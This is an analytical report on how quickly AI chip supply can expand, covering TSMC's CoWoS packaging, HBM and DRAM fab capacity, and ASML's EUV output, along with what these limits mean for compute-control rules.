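Buying an existing building can save time. By December 2024 TSMC had acquired a factory in Tainan from Innolux, a Taiwanese display-panel maker, and planned to begin small-scale CoWoS production there by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). TSMC lists Tainan as one of two places where it expanded advanced packaging in 2025, so the conversion seems to have kept roughly to schedule. In January 2026 TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) reported that the company would add a second CoWoS plant at the site. By July, according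 to Eastmoney, crews were working around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new plants.

Packaging is also cheap compared with making wafers. TSMC allocated 70% to 80% of the budget it announced in July 2026, or at least $42 billion, to advanced wafer processes, and at most $12.8 billion to packaging and the items reported with it. TSMC can therefore expand CoWoS very quickly with less than a third of what it spends on advanced fabs.

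Companies other than TSMC also do some of this packaging. The research arm of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast in mid-2025 that world capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging would be 1.313 million wafers in 2026, with 28% of it in "CoWoS-like" processes run by other firms. That share is about 31,000 wafers a month. By June 2026, TrendForce was relaying a much higher estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at OSATs and close to 200,000 for the whole industry. Amkor had won orders from Nvidia, and SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging firm, had won orders from Huawei. AsiaAI.FYI also lists UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, among the firms that were taking TSMC's overflow.

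If TSMC has 130,000 wafers a month and the others have 55,000, its share is about 70%, well below the 90% in Akimitsu's concentration score. The minimum score falls from 8,100 to about 4,900. The 70% figure probably understates TSMC's share of packaging for the most powerful chips, because DIGITIMES expected only about 8% of high-end data-centre accelerators to use CoWoS-like packaging in 2025. OSAT lines may be able to package many wafers but not the largest or newest designs. Even so, a control that covered only TSMC would miss a substantial and growing amount of capacity.

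### Why forecasts have been too low

In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC's packaging capacity would grow by 26% in 2026, reaching 88,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. That implies about 70,000 at the end of 2025, which agrees with later estimates, but the forecast for 2026 looks much too low. If TSMC reaches 130,000, its capacity will have grown by 86% in 2026 and will be 48% larger than DIGITIMES forecast.

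TSMC added far more capacity than DIGITIMES had expected, and customers still couldn't get all they wanted. DIGITIMES had thought a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely, which was sensible at the time. It expected shipments of Nvidia's high-end GPUs to grow more slowly and US export restrictions to cut sales of accelerators to China sharply, while TSMC, Amkor and SJ Semiconductor were all adding lines.

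Other forecasts were also too low. In May 2024, AnandTech reported that TSMC planned to expand capacity by over 60% a year until at least 2026, which would more than quadruple the 2023 level. Growth of 60% a year from the 2023 estimates gives roughly 53,000 to 66,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC had said "over" 60%, so it wasn't strictly wrong, but anyone who planned around 60% would have expected half of what TSMC went on to build. A Taiwanese newspaper report from December 2024, relayed by TrendForce, put the figure for the end of 2026 at 90,000. TSMC's later plan for 110,000 was also too low.

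Equipment lead times explain why a capacity forecast can be good six months ahead but poor eighteen months ahead. Capacity that will open within about nine months depends mostly on machines that TSMC has already ordered, and equipment makers know about those orders. TSMC can still change its plans for later capacity. Around January 2026, according to TMTPost, it revised its CoWoS targets for both 2026 and 2027 because of urgent orders from Google and other customers. An eighteen-month forecast of wafer capacity is therefore mainly a forecast of demand.

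Capacity could instead fall short of the 2027 target. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that the schedule for the company's new plants in Arizona, some of them for packaging, would depend on the market. TSMC could also delay machines for Taiwan if AI companies cut their spending. The schedule is tight even without such delays. In July TSMC had not yet divided its orders among equipment makers. Machines ordered at the end of August would arrive between the end of March and the end of May 2027, leaving seven to nine months to install them and bring the lines to full output. Three quarters is about the fastest ramp that He has described.

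Someone drafting a rule in July 2026 for the end of 2027 would be forecasting about as far ahead as DIGITIMES was in mid-2025. If the target of 200,000 wafers a month were off by the same factor of 1.48, actual capacity could be anywhere from 135,000 to almost 300,000. One past error is weak evidence for how wide the range should be, but a range that wide is more realistic than a single number.

### Why doubling wafers doesn't double chips

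Accelerators are getting larger, so fewer fit on each packaging wafer. Engineers measure an interposer's area in reticle fields, where one field is the area of a single lithographic exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres or 858 square millimetres. CoWoS-S interposers are limited to 3.3 fields, but in 2026 TSMC began volume production of packages with 5.5-field interposers.

A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of π × 150², or about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing by the area of each interposer gives a first estimate of how many fit:

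- 3.3 fields: 70,700 ÷ (3.3 × 858) = 25.0
- 5.5 fields: 70,700 ÷ (5.5 × 858) = 15.0

Both numbers are far too high, because interposers are rectangular and the wafer is round. If the interposers are square and the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, they must fit in a circle 294 millimetres across. The smaller interposer is 53.2 millimetres on a side, and sixteen fit in rows of two, four, four, four and two. The larger is 68.7 millimetres on a side, and nine fit in a three-by-three block, whose diagonal of about 291 millimetres is just less than the circle's diameter. Real interposers aren't exactly square and need small gaps between them for cutting, so the true counts may differ by one or two.

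| Interposer size | Packages per wafer, by area | Packages per wafer, after edge losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 fields | 25 | 16 |
| 5.5 fields | 15 | 9 |

If TSMC doubled its wafer output and moved every product from the smaller size to the larger, it would make 2 × 9/16, or 1.125, times as many packages. Its estimated capacity is 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, enough for 1.12 million of the smaller packages a month, and 130,000 at the end of 2026, enough for 1.17 million of the larger ones. Wafer capacity would grow by 86% and the number of packages by 4%. The real increase in packages is larger because many products in 2026 still use smaller interposers.

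Each larger package has room for more logic and memory. In the same example, the total interposer area in finished packages grows by 74%, so the amount of computing grows almost as fast as the number of wafers. A rule based on the number of accelerators would show almost no change, even though AI developers would be getting far more computing power. A rule based on packaging wafers would track that growth much more closely, as long as designers kept dividing the space between logic and memory in about the same way, but it would not capture improvements in the logic dies.

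Better yields can't add much more output. TrendForce reports that, according to He, more than 98% of the 5.5-field packages work, and as many as 99% for some products. If both figures are right, eliminating all remaining failures would raise output by no more than about 2%, so nearly all further growth has to come from new lines or from fitting more onto each wafer.

The next package sizes make the edge problem much worse. TSMC plans to produce a package of 14 fields in 2028, with 20 stacks of HBM and about ten large compute dies, the same number as in five Rubins. A wafer has enough area for almost six of these packages, but four can't fit in a two-by-two block whatever their proportions. The wafer holds three if each is about 148 by 81 millimetres, which leaves nearly half of it wasted.

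### What could slow the expansion

The high-end substrates beneath the interposers use Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) to insulate their layers of copper wiring. Larger interposers need larger substrates, so demand for substrate area can rise quickly even when the number of packages barely changes. In August 2026, He said that the shortage of ABF substrates might be second only to the shortage of memory over the next few years, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026).

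Customers have responded by buying from several substrate makers. This protects them against a shortage but complicates packaging, because substrates from different makers bend and conduct heat differently, and TSMC has to control its process for all of them. He also said that once a package exceeds three reticle fields, every component in it has to meet car-industry quality standards to keep failures acceptably rare. A substrate maker that can supply ordinary chips may therefore not be able to supply these larger packages.

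He runs the packaging business, so he has an incentive to blame parts that other companies make. He also said that CoWoS supply was "very close" to demand, only a month after Wei had told investors that packaging was limiting customers' growth. But his warning about substrates doesn't depend on whether packaging lines were still scarce, because extra lines can't make up for missing substrates.

The shortage of 3-nanometre logic wafers can also slow the growth of packaging capacity, since TSMC has little reason to install machines that would stand idle. This kind of slowdown is a poor basis for a rule because TSMC could start ordering machines again as soon as it expected more wafers, and the machines arrive within months.

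AI chips also share some of TSMC's packaging resources with phones. DIGITIMES expected Apple's A20 phone processor to move to a TSMC process called WMCM, which uses some of the same capacity for placing chips on wafers. In September 2026 Chen named Nvidia and Apple as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. AI chip designers could eventually outbid phone makers for this shared capacity, as they already can for logic wafers. How much they could gain depends on how easily TSMC can switch machines between WMCM and AI chip packaging.

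Equipment supply has also become a concern. In July TSMC's finance chief said the company didn't foresee any bottlenecks in its expansion plans. On the October call, according to 张, he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply but said TSMC had prepared with its suppliers well in advance. He was talking about the company's whole expansion, including fabs, so the remark doesn't show that packaging machines in particular were scarce.

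### What could replace CoWoS

Intel's EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) does the same job without an interposer. Intel sets small pieces of silicon into the substrate beneath the edges of neighbouring dies, and these bridges carry the dense wiring between the dies. The newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. AsiaAI.FYI says it will likely be used in custom chips for Google and Amazon.

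Intel says EMIB-T can already support assemblies of more than six reticle fields and will exceed eight in 2026 and twelve by 2028. Wei told investors in October 2026 that he didn't think anyone except TSMC could make packages of five fields in volume. Both statements can be true, since Intel was describing what its technology allows and Wei was talking about what factories were already producing. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would take over the work if a competitor failed to deliver, Wei didn't answer directly but said getting customers' products to market was the first priority. Designers who choose EMIB therefore can't count on returning to CoWoS if Intel runs late.

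EMIB could relieve a shortage of interposers but not of substrates. Intel builds the bridges into the substrate, so its customers also need large, complicated substrates.

TSMC's own successor is CoPoS, or Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. Chen (2026), in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, describes this "round-to-square" change as a way past the cost and capacity limits of packaging large AI chips. A square panel 300 millimetres on a side has only 27% more area than a 300-millimetre wafer, but it would hold six of the 148-by-81-millimetre packages instead of three.

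Panels need new machines and materials, a difficulty Mike Hung of ASE pointed out in 2024. According to TrendForce, TSMC set up a development line at its subsidiary VisEra in 2025 and aims to begin pilot production in mid-2027. Wei gave a similar timeline in July 2026, when he said a cheaper alternative to CoWoS was about a year from being mature enough for production. TrendForce expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to be the first to use CoPoS, with full-scale production in 2028 or 2029 at Chiayi in Taiwan and in Arizona.

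CoWoS will probably remain the main process for packaging AI chips through 2028. TrendForce expects one version of it, CoWoS-L, to still be the mainstream choice that year, I-Connect007 reported in September 2026. But a limit written in CoWoS wafers per month would already miss chips that Intel packages with EMIB, and from about 2028 it would also miss those that TSMC packages on panels. A limit on the total area of finished packages could cover all of them, but inspectors would have to know the size of every product as well as the number of wafers.

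## Measuring how fast high-bandwidth memory capacity grows

HBM capacity takes longer to expand than CoWoS capacity because the memory dies come from DRAM fabs, which take years to build. Stacking the dies is packaging work, and capacity for it can grow about as quickly as TSMC's packaging capacity.

Memory makers can produce more HBM by moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, adding lines that stack and bond the dies, or building fabs.

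| Way to get more HBM | Time to extra output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Move existing DRAM wafers to HBM | more than two quarters | each gigabyte of HBM costs three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM |
| Add stacking and bonding lines | about two years with a new building | supply of DRAM dies to stack |
| Build a DRAM fab | nearly three years to first wafers, over three to full output | construction and cleanroom space |

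These times apply to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which already know how to make HBM. A company may have to do more than one of these things at once, since extra dies are useless without lines to stack them.

### Taking wafers from ordinary memory

The same fab can make dies for ordinary DRAM and for HBM, so a memory maker can raise HBM output without adding wafer capacity. The extra HBM still takes time to reach customers. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that an HBM wafer takes more than two quarters to go from the start of production to a finished stack.

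Making HBM displaces a large amount of ordinary memory. HBM's vertical connections and extra circuits take up space on each die, and grinding and stacking ruin some working dies. For example, if HBM needed twice the silicon per gigabyte and only two-thirds of it survived, each gigabyte would use three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory. Micron's ratio for HBM3E is also about three. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four in 2026 as the industry moved to HBM4, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027.

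Suppose a maker moves 10,000 wafers a month to HBM, and each wafer would have given 2,400 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

| Each month | At a ratio of 3 | At a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM lost | 24 million GB | 24 million GB |
| HBM gained | 8 million GB | 6 million GB |
| Rubin GPUs supplied, at 288 GB each | 27,800 | 20,800 |

The lost DRAM would have supplied 1.5 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. The HBM4 in one Rubin GPU displaces enough DRAM for about 72 of these laptops, regardless of how much memory a wafer produces.

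The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM accounts for roughly 9% of industry-wide DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, it takes about 23% of DRAM wafers. Doubling HBM output without adding capacity would take another 23% of the wafers and cut ordinary DRAM output by about 30%.

Weak sales of phones and computers can free some wafers for HBM, but a wafer yields only about a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would yield enough HBM to meet roughly 26% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected a fall of 10–15%, which would cover 11–16%.

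Memory makers also need a financial reason to switch to HBM. At a ratio of three, a gigabyte of HBM has to sell for three times the price of ordinary DRAM to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and it costs more to process. HBM used to sell for well above that. But its makers had agreed their 2026 prices in advance, and the price of ordinary DRAM then rose so fast that its profit margins approached or passed HBM's. Micron reported that the gross margin of its unit selling memory for cars and embedded devices rose from 26% to 79% in a year, and Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports an even higher margin for its consumer business. For most of 2026, a company could therefore earn less from a wafer by moving it to HBM.

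The incentive to make HBM began to recover when makers negotiated prices for 2027. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that the new HBM prices would significantly narrow the profitability gap with ordinary DRAM (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Micron had said much the same a month earlier. AI chip designers can thus still get more HBM by paying more, but they would be bidding partly against their own industry, because AI servers also need ordinary memory. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's newest racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

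### Adding stacking lines

SK Hynix's P&T7 plant in Cheongju, South Korea, will package and test HBM. In January 2026 the company planned to build it in about twenty months, from April 2026 to the end of 2027. In July its board approved 7.09 trillion won ($4.83 billion) to speed up construction without raising the total budget of 19 trillion won (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout*).

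Micron's plant in Singapore has a similar timetable. The company broke ground in January 2025, and in September it expected the plant to start adding to its HBM supply in 2027, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Both projects take about as long as a new TSMC packaging plant. A maker that has empty cleanroom space can add lines sooner because it only has to install the machines.

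Adding capacity in a new country takes longer. When SK Hynix announced a packaging plant in Indiana in April 2024, it planned to start production in the second half of 2028, more than four years later. TrendForce reported in late 2025 that the company was still preparing to build the plant.

Making shorter stacks can also spread a limited supply of DRAM dies across more GPUs. A GPU with eight twelve-die stacks uses 96 dies, while one with eight eight-die stacks uses 64, so the same DRAM can supply 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory. According to 董, Chinese media reported in October 2026 that Nvidia was making this kind of change. SK Hynix didn't name the customer but told analysts that buyers wanted shorter stacks so they could build more accelerators while HBM was scarce. It said that larger dies in HBM4E would make up for much of the lost capacity.

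Using twelve stacks instead of eight moves some of the pressure from DRAM fabs to packaging plants, because it requires four more base dies and more testing and assembly. SK Hynix said it had already allowed for this in its production plans.

### Building new DRAM fabs

SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju shows how long a DRAM fab takes when nothing goes badly wrong. In October 2024 the company expected it to contribute to DRAM output from 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "Increased Infrastructure Investment Next Year"*. A year later, Asia Business Daily reported that SK Hynix had opened the building ahead of schedule, after two years of construction, and was bringing in the first machines. In October 2026 the company said M15X would reach full capacity by the end of the year, a little over three years after construction began (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit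 of $62.8 bil*).

SK Hynix's next fab, at Yongin, is following a similar path. Construction began in early 2025. By November 2026 the first phase had a complete frame and was more than 85% finished, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. The first cleanroom opens in February 2027, but the first production wafers come only in the last quarter of that year. An announced "opening" can therefore come eight to ten months before any output.

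| Plant | Adds | Earlier plan | Latest plan, and when announced or reported | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X | DRAM for HBM | output from 2026 | full capacity by end of 2026 (October 2026) | on time |
| SK Hynix P&T7 | stacking and testing | complete by end of 2027 | faster construction (July 2026) | earlier |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab, phase 1 | DRAM | building complete May 2027 | cleanroom February 2027, wafers in fourth quarter (November 2026) | about three months earlier |
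| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab, phase 2 | DRAM | | construction complete June 2028 (November 2026) | |
| SK Hynix Indiana | HBM packaging | | second half of 2028 (April 2024) | |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | memory | work paused in 2024 | operating in 2028 (November 2025) | restarted |
| Samsung Yongin, first fab | chips | 2030 or 2031 | 2029 (July 2026) | one to two years earlier |
| Micron Idaho, first fab | DRAM | production from 2025 | first wafers in mid-2027 (December 2025) | about two years later |
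| Micron Singapore | HBM assembly and testing | | supply from 2027 (September 2025) | |
| Micron New York, first fab | DRAM | construction from 2024 | supply from 2030 (December 2025) | later |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The plans for M15X and the first phase at Yongin were current in late 2026, with the machines or the building already in place. Samsung's 2029 date comes from unnamed industry sources cited in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). The dates for Indiana and P5 are older company targets. Samsung has also been equipping more of P4, another fab it already operates at Pyeongtaek, for its newest DRAM process. Using an existing building avoids most of the construction time.

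The longest delays began before the shortage. When Micron broke ground in Idaho in September 2022, it hoped to start production in 2025, but memory prices then collapsed and the industry cut investment. Chen (2026) reported in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* that the company had broken ground in New York "ahead of schedule", though this was still well after the construction date in its original plan. High prices have since brought several projects forward, but mostly by months, because fabs take a long time to build.

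SK Hynix is trying to shorten the wait for later fabs. In August 2026 its board approved 54 trillion won for a second fab at Yongin and another, called M17, at Cheongju (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). If construction started right after approval and the fabs take as long as the first one at Yongin, they would produce their first wafers around mid-2029. The company's finance chief said in October that it would finish the outer buildings early, then open cleanrooms in stages and bring in machines as demand required (정 and 황, 2026, *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*).

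Memory makers can also get more bits from their existing fabs by moving to a newer process with smaller memory cells. Samsung's 1c process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a process, two generations older, if yields are equal, according to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026). Yields on a new process are usually lower at first, and a line loses output while engineers change its machines. Each step has also become harder. DRAM density only about doubled over the past decade, compared with roughly a hundredfold increase per decade at the industry's peak. SK Hynix's finance chief also said that scaling had become harder when he explained why the company needed so much new factory space.

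### Passing the customer's tests

Before a finished HBM stack can go into an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia has to qualify it by testing whether it runs fast enough, stays within its heat and power limits, and keeps working inside the complete package. If it fails, the supplier may have to redesign the DRAM die and start new wafers, so each new attempt can take months.

Samsung announced its twelve-high HBM3E in February 2024. That May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had not passed Nvidia's tests because of problems with heat and power consumption. Nvidia's chief executive denied that the chips had failed and said the engineering work was unfinished. Korean newspapers reported that the twelve-high part passed in September 2025, about a year and a half after Samsung announced it.

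During that time Samsung had fabs, stacking lines and a working product, and it could sell HBM to AMD and others, but it couldn't relieve Nvidia's shortage of twelve-high HBM3E. An estimate of world HBM capacity would have counted Samsung's lines in full, even though Nvidia, the largest customer, couldn't use much of what they made. Samsung's later recovery, from 22% of the market at the end of 2025 to 33% by mid-2026, fits this account.

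A supplier that qualifies late may also miss most of a product's life. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in its own shipments and revenue in the last quarter of 2026, only about a year after Samsung's twelve-high HBM3E reportedly qualified. For HBM4, Nvidia asked for data rates of around 11 gigabits per second per connection, well above the 8 in the basic specification. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought SK Hynix and Samsung were getting closer to that speed while Micron lagged. Qualification also depends partly on how much the customer needs memory, because Nvidia can loosen such a requirement to get more supply.

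### Selling memory years ahead

By autumn 2026 memory makers had sold much of their future output. SK Hynix had long-term agreements with 14 large customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Most of these agreements last five years and include deposits and an agreed price range, according to 董. The company described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but it was counting amounts still under negotiation.

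Micron's commitments were firmer for the near future. *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* (鲍, 2026) reports that by the end of September, customers had committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output. The company's 26 long-term agreements were worth about $150 billion, and some ran to 2031. Customers must pay even if they don't take the memory, and they had backed the agreements with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

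These deposits make the contracts better evidence of demand than ordinary orders, because padding an order costs much more when the buyer has to pay for it anyway. During the pandemic, according to Patel and colleagues, buyers ordered two or three times what they needed, and suppliers struggled to tell real demand from panic buying. SK Hynix's statement that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply is weaker evidence, because it covers requests as well as contracts.

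The reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and lithography machines go further, but the company isn't short of money, and another trillion won from a customer wouldn't speed up the construction of a cleanroom. SK Hynix planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, nearly twice what its board approved in August for the two new fabs.

Customer money can still affect when a supplier decides to build. A memory maker that fears a glut will hold back, and SK Hynix has kept investment to around 35% of its average sales over three years, according to TrendForce. If sales were 100 in each of the first two years and 400 in the third, the average would be 200 and the company would invest about 70, less than a fifth of its latest sales. A five-year contract with a deposit makes it safer to invest sooner. Micron's finance chief said its contracts made the company confident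 enough in demand to start new fabs early. It planned to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, with most of the increase going into buildings.

### When suppliers expect the shortage to end

In October 2025 SK Hynix expected HBM to be in short supply through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. A year later it expected the wider memory shortage to last through 2030. The expected end had moved back three years in one year, though the two forecasts cover slightly different products. In September 2026 Micron gave no end date, but said it expected supply to be much tighter in its 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026.

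Suppliers have a reason to predict long shortages while they negotiate long contracts. Another reason to be cautious about such predictions is that previous memory booms usually turned into slumps within a year or two, as Patel and colleagues show. Sales of Windows computers caused a shortage in 1993, companies announced about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60%. The price of one common DRAM chip fell 46% from its peak in the first half of 2010 to November. Patel and colleagues still expect the AI boom to be larger and last longer than these earlier booms.

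The forecast for 2027 is the most certain, because a fab that companies haven't started building can't produce wafers by then. Supply becomes much less certain from 2028. Samsung's P5, the second phase of SK Hynix's first Yongin fab and possibly several more fabs will open between then and 2030. In June 2026, SK Hynix said that it was bringing its Yongin timetable forward by twelve years and that even this wouldn't meet projected AI demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). If AI companies spend less than SK Hynix projects, the same fabs could create a glut.

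### Accelerators that do without HBM

Designers can avoid the HBM shortage by using other kinds of memory, but they lose speed, capacity or both. GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, sits in chips around the processor on a circuit board, so it needs neither stacking nor an interposer. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 and reads about 1.8 terabytes a second. Three of these cards hold as much as one Rubin GPU, but they take about 54 milliseconds to read their full memory, compared with 13 milliseconds for the Rubin.

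That disadvantage matters less when a model reads a prompt, because the chip can process many tokens each time it loads the weights. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a chip for this job, the Rubin CPX, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7. A data centre could use chips like it to read prompts and save its HBM for writing answers.

LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, offers more capacity for less money but is slower still. Nvidia's Vera processor has up to 1.5 terabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about 1.25 seconds. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced an accelerator card with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, and Intel announced a GPU with 160 gigabytes. Both companies aimed these products at running models, not training the largest ones.

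GDDR and LPDDR are types of DRAM, so the shortage of DRAM wafers affects them too, but each wafer yields three to four times as many gigabytes of either as it would of HBM. A rule that restricts only HBM would leave GDDR and LPDDR available to anyone willing to accept slower chips.

The third option is SRAM, which designers build into the logic die. It is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per gigabyte. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes, so matching the capacity of one Rubin would take more than 1,250 of them. Cerebras makes each processor from almost an entire wafer and fits 44 gigabytes on it. Matching one Rubin would take seven of these wafers, enough to make about 200 ordinary accelerators, before counting defects. SRAM therefore suits customers who will pay for very quick answers, but it replaces a memory shortage with a much larger demand for logic wafers.

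### Where HBM grows like packaging and where it grows like a fab

SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027, limited by supply. CoWoS capacity was on course to grow by 86% in 2026. HBM can grow faster than DRAM as a whole, but only by taking a larger share of DRAM wafers.

A simple model shows how long this can last. One unit is the wafer capacity needed to make 1% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026 as ordinary memory. Ordinary DRAM then takes 91 units, and HBM takes 27 because it needs three times the wafer capacity per bit. The model assumes that total capacity grows by 25% a year, capacity for ordinary DRAM stays flat, and HBM gets the rest.

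| Year | Total DRAM capacity | Capacity for HBM | HBM growth factor over the year | HBM's share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 118 | 27 | | 23% |
| 2027 | 148 | 57 | 2.1 | 38% |
| 2028 | 184 | 93 | 1.7 | 51% |
| 2029 | 230 | 139 | 1.5 | 61% |

HBM output doubles in the first year, about as fast as CoWoS capacity. Growth then slows towards 25% because HBM already uses more of the industry's wafers and has fewer left to gain. The first-year figure is optimistic. If ordinary DRAM grew by 15% instead of staying flat, HBM would grow by 59% in 2027 instead of 109%. If ordinary DRAM stayed flat but the ratio rose from three to four, HBM would grow by only about 57%.

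Stacking lines are therefore much like CoWoS lines, and a rule that depends on a shortage of them would probably work for about two years before new plants opened. DRAM wafer capacity takes as long to build as other advanced fab capacity, and the newest processes also need EUV machines. Moving wafers to HBM can hide this difference for a year or two.

SK Hynix's plan to build early and install machines later could narrow the difference again. At Yongin, it takes eight to ten months to get from the first open cleanroom to the first wafers, compared with nearly three years from the start of construction. Once several finished buildings are partly empty, possibly from 2028, memory makers could respond to new demand almost as quickly as TSMC's packaging plants do. Estimates of future HBM supply that count only working production lines would miss that spare space.

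## Comparing chip fabs and lithography, and estimating how long a shortage lasts

TSMC's logic fabs take about as long to build as DRAM fabs, and both need EUV machines from ASML. In March 2026, Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that ASML would become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. CoWoS packaging and electricity had limited AI earlier, but companies could expand both fairly quickly, which shifts the limit to whatever takes longest to expand.

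### How long a new fab takes

A chipmaker first needs a site with enough land, power and water. Builders put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom. Engineers then install the machines, connect them to gas, chemical and power supplies, and run test wafers until the process works reliably and customers accept the chips. During the ramp, the company adds machines and raises the share of working dies until the fab reaches full output.

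TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production (quoted in SemiWiki). Investors had been asking about Terafab, Elon Musk's chipmaking project, so he had a reason to make the business sound hard to enter. But his figures fit the fabs that other companies have built or are building.

| Stage | Usual time | Examples |
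|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | varies widely | Micron broke ground in New York well after its planned start in 2024 |
| Shell and cleanroom | two to three years | SK Hynix, Yongin: about two years to the first cleanroom |
| Machines, qualification and ramp | one to two years | SK Hynix, M15X: about 14 months from the first machines to full capacity |

According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), construction of its second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but volume production would not begin until the second half of 2027. That leaves at least fourteen months of further work before volume production, and the ramp to full output comes after that.

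TSMC's Wei told investors in July that it takes more than five years to go from developing a technology to making it in high volume, and five to seven years for A14, the process that follows the company's 2-nanometre generation. These figures include inventing the process and designing products for it. A company that wants more wafers from a process it already runs needs three to five years, while a newcomer without a working process should expect to need more than five.

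The date of an announcement is a poor guide to how long a fab takes to build. In the April call, TSMC described a new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that would begin volume production in the first half of 2027, about a year later. If a fab takes at least two years to build, TSMC had almost certainly started construction well before the call, so measuring from the announcement would understate the lead time.

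### Why TSMC can't add 3-nanometre wafers quickly

TSMC was short of cleanroom space for 3-nanometre lines partly because of how it normally plans. Wei explained in April that the company doesn't usually add capacity to a process once it has reached its planned size. It also keeps its land in Taiwan for the newest process, because that process has to stay close to the research teams. In 2026 that was the 2-nanometre process, which was filling new buildings in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. When AI chip designers moved to 3-nanometre wafers at the same time, TSMC had no empty cleanroom for more machines.

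Besides converting 5-nanometre machines, TSMC raised the output of its existing lines and shared capacity between processes. It also planned to close two old fabs that use smaller wafers and give the space to leading-edge products.

These measures seem to have worked for a while. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the 3-nanometre share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25% to 30%, while the 5-nanometre share fell from 36% to 33%. Total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $40.2 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3-nanometre revenue grew by about a third in three months, far faster than new buildings would allow. Higher prices or the timing of deliveries may explain some of the rise, but TSMC probably shipped more wafers too.

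Conversion can't supply that kind of growth for long, because AI data centres also need wafers made on older processes. ASML told investors in July that chipmakers were still investing in 5- and 4-nanometre capacity for the range of chips that AI products need, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). When TSMC converts 5-nanometre machines to ease the shortage on newer processes, it may therefore worsen a shortage on older ones.

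TSMC said in July that it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. But these projects will take too long to build to add much supply in 2026. For this reason, TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* predicted that supply would stay tight for about three years.

### How many EUV machines ASML can make

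Most EUV machines in use are what ASML calls low-NA. NA, or numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a higher value allows finer patterns. ASML (2026) gave its production plans for low-NA machines in July.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 65 | expected output |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | under study in July 2026 |

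ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that the company would have enough capacity to meet demand, although customers were still changing their forecasts. Three months later he said planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company was looking for ways to exceed its 2028 plan, and that some customers had asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030. Customers had raised their plans during those three months, as Gore-Langton (2026) also describes in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, while ASML hadn't cut its own.

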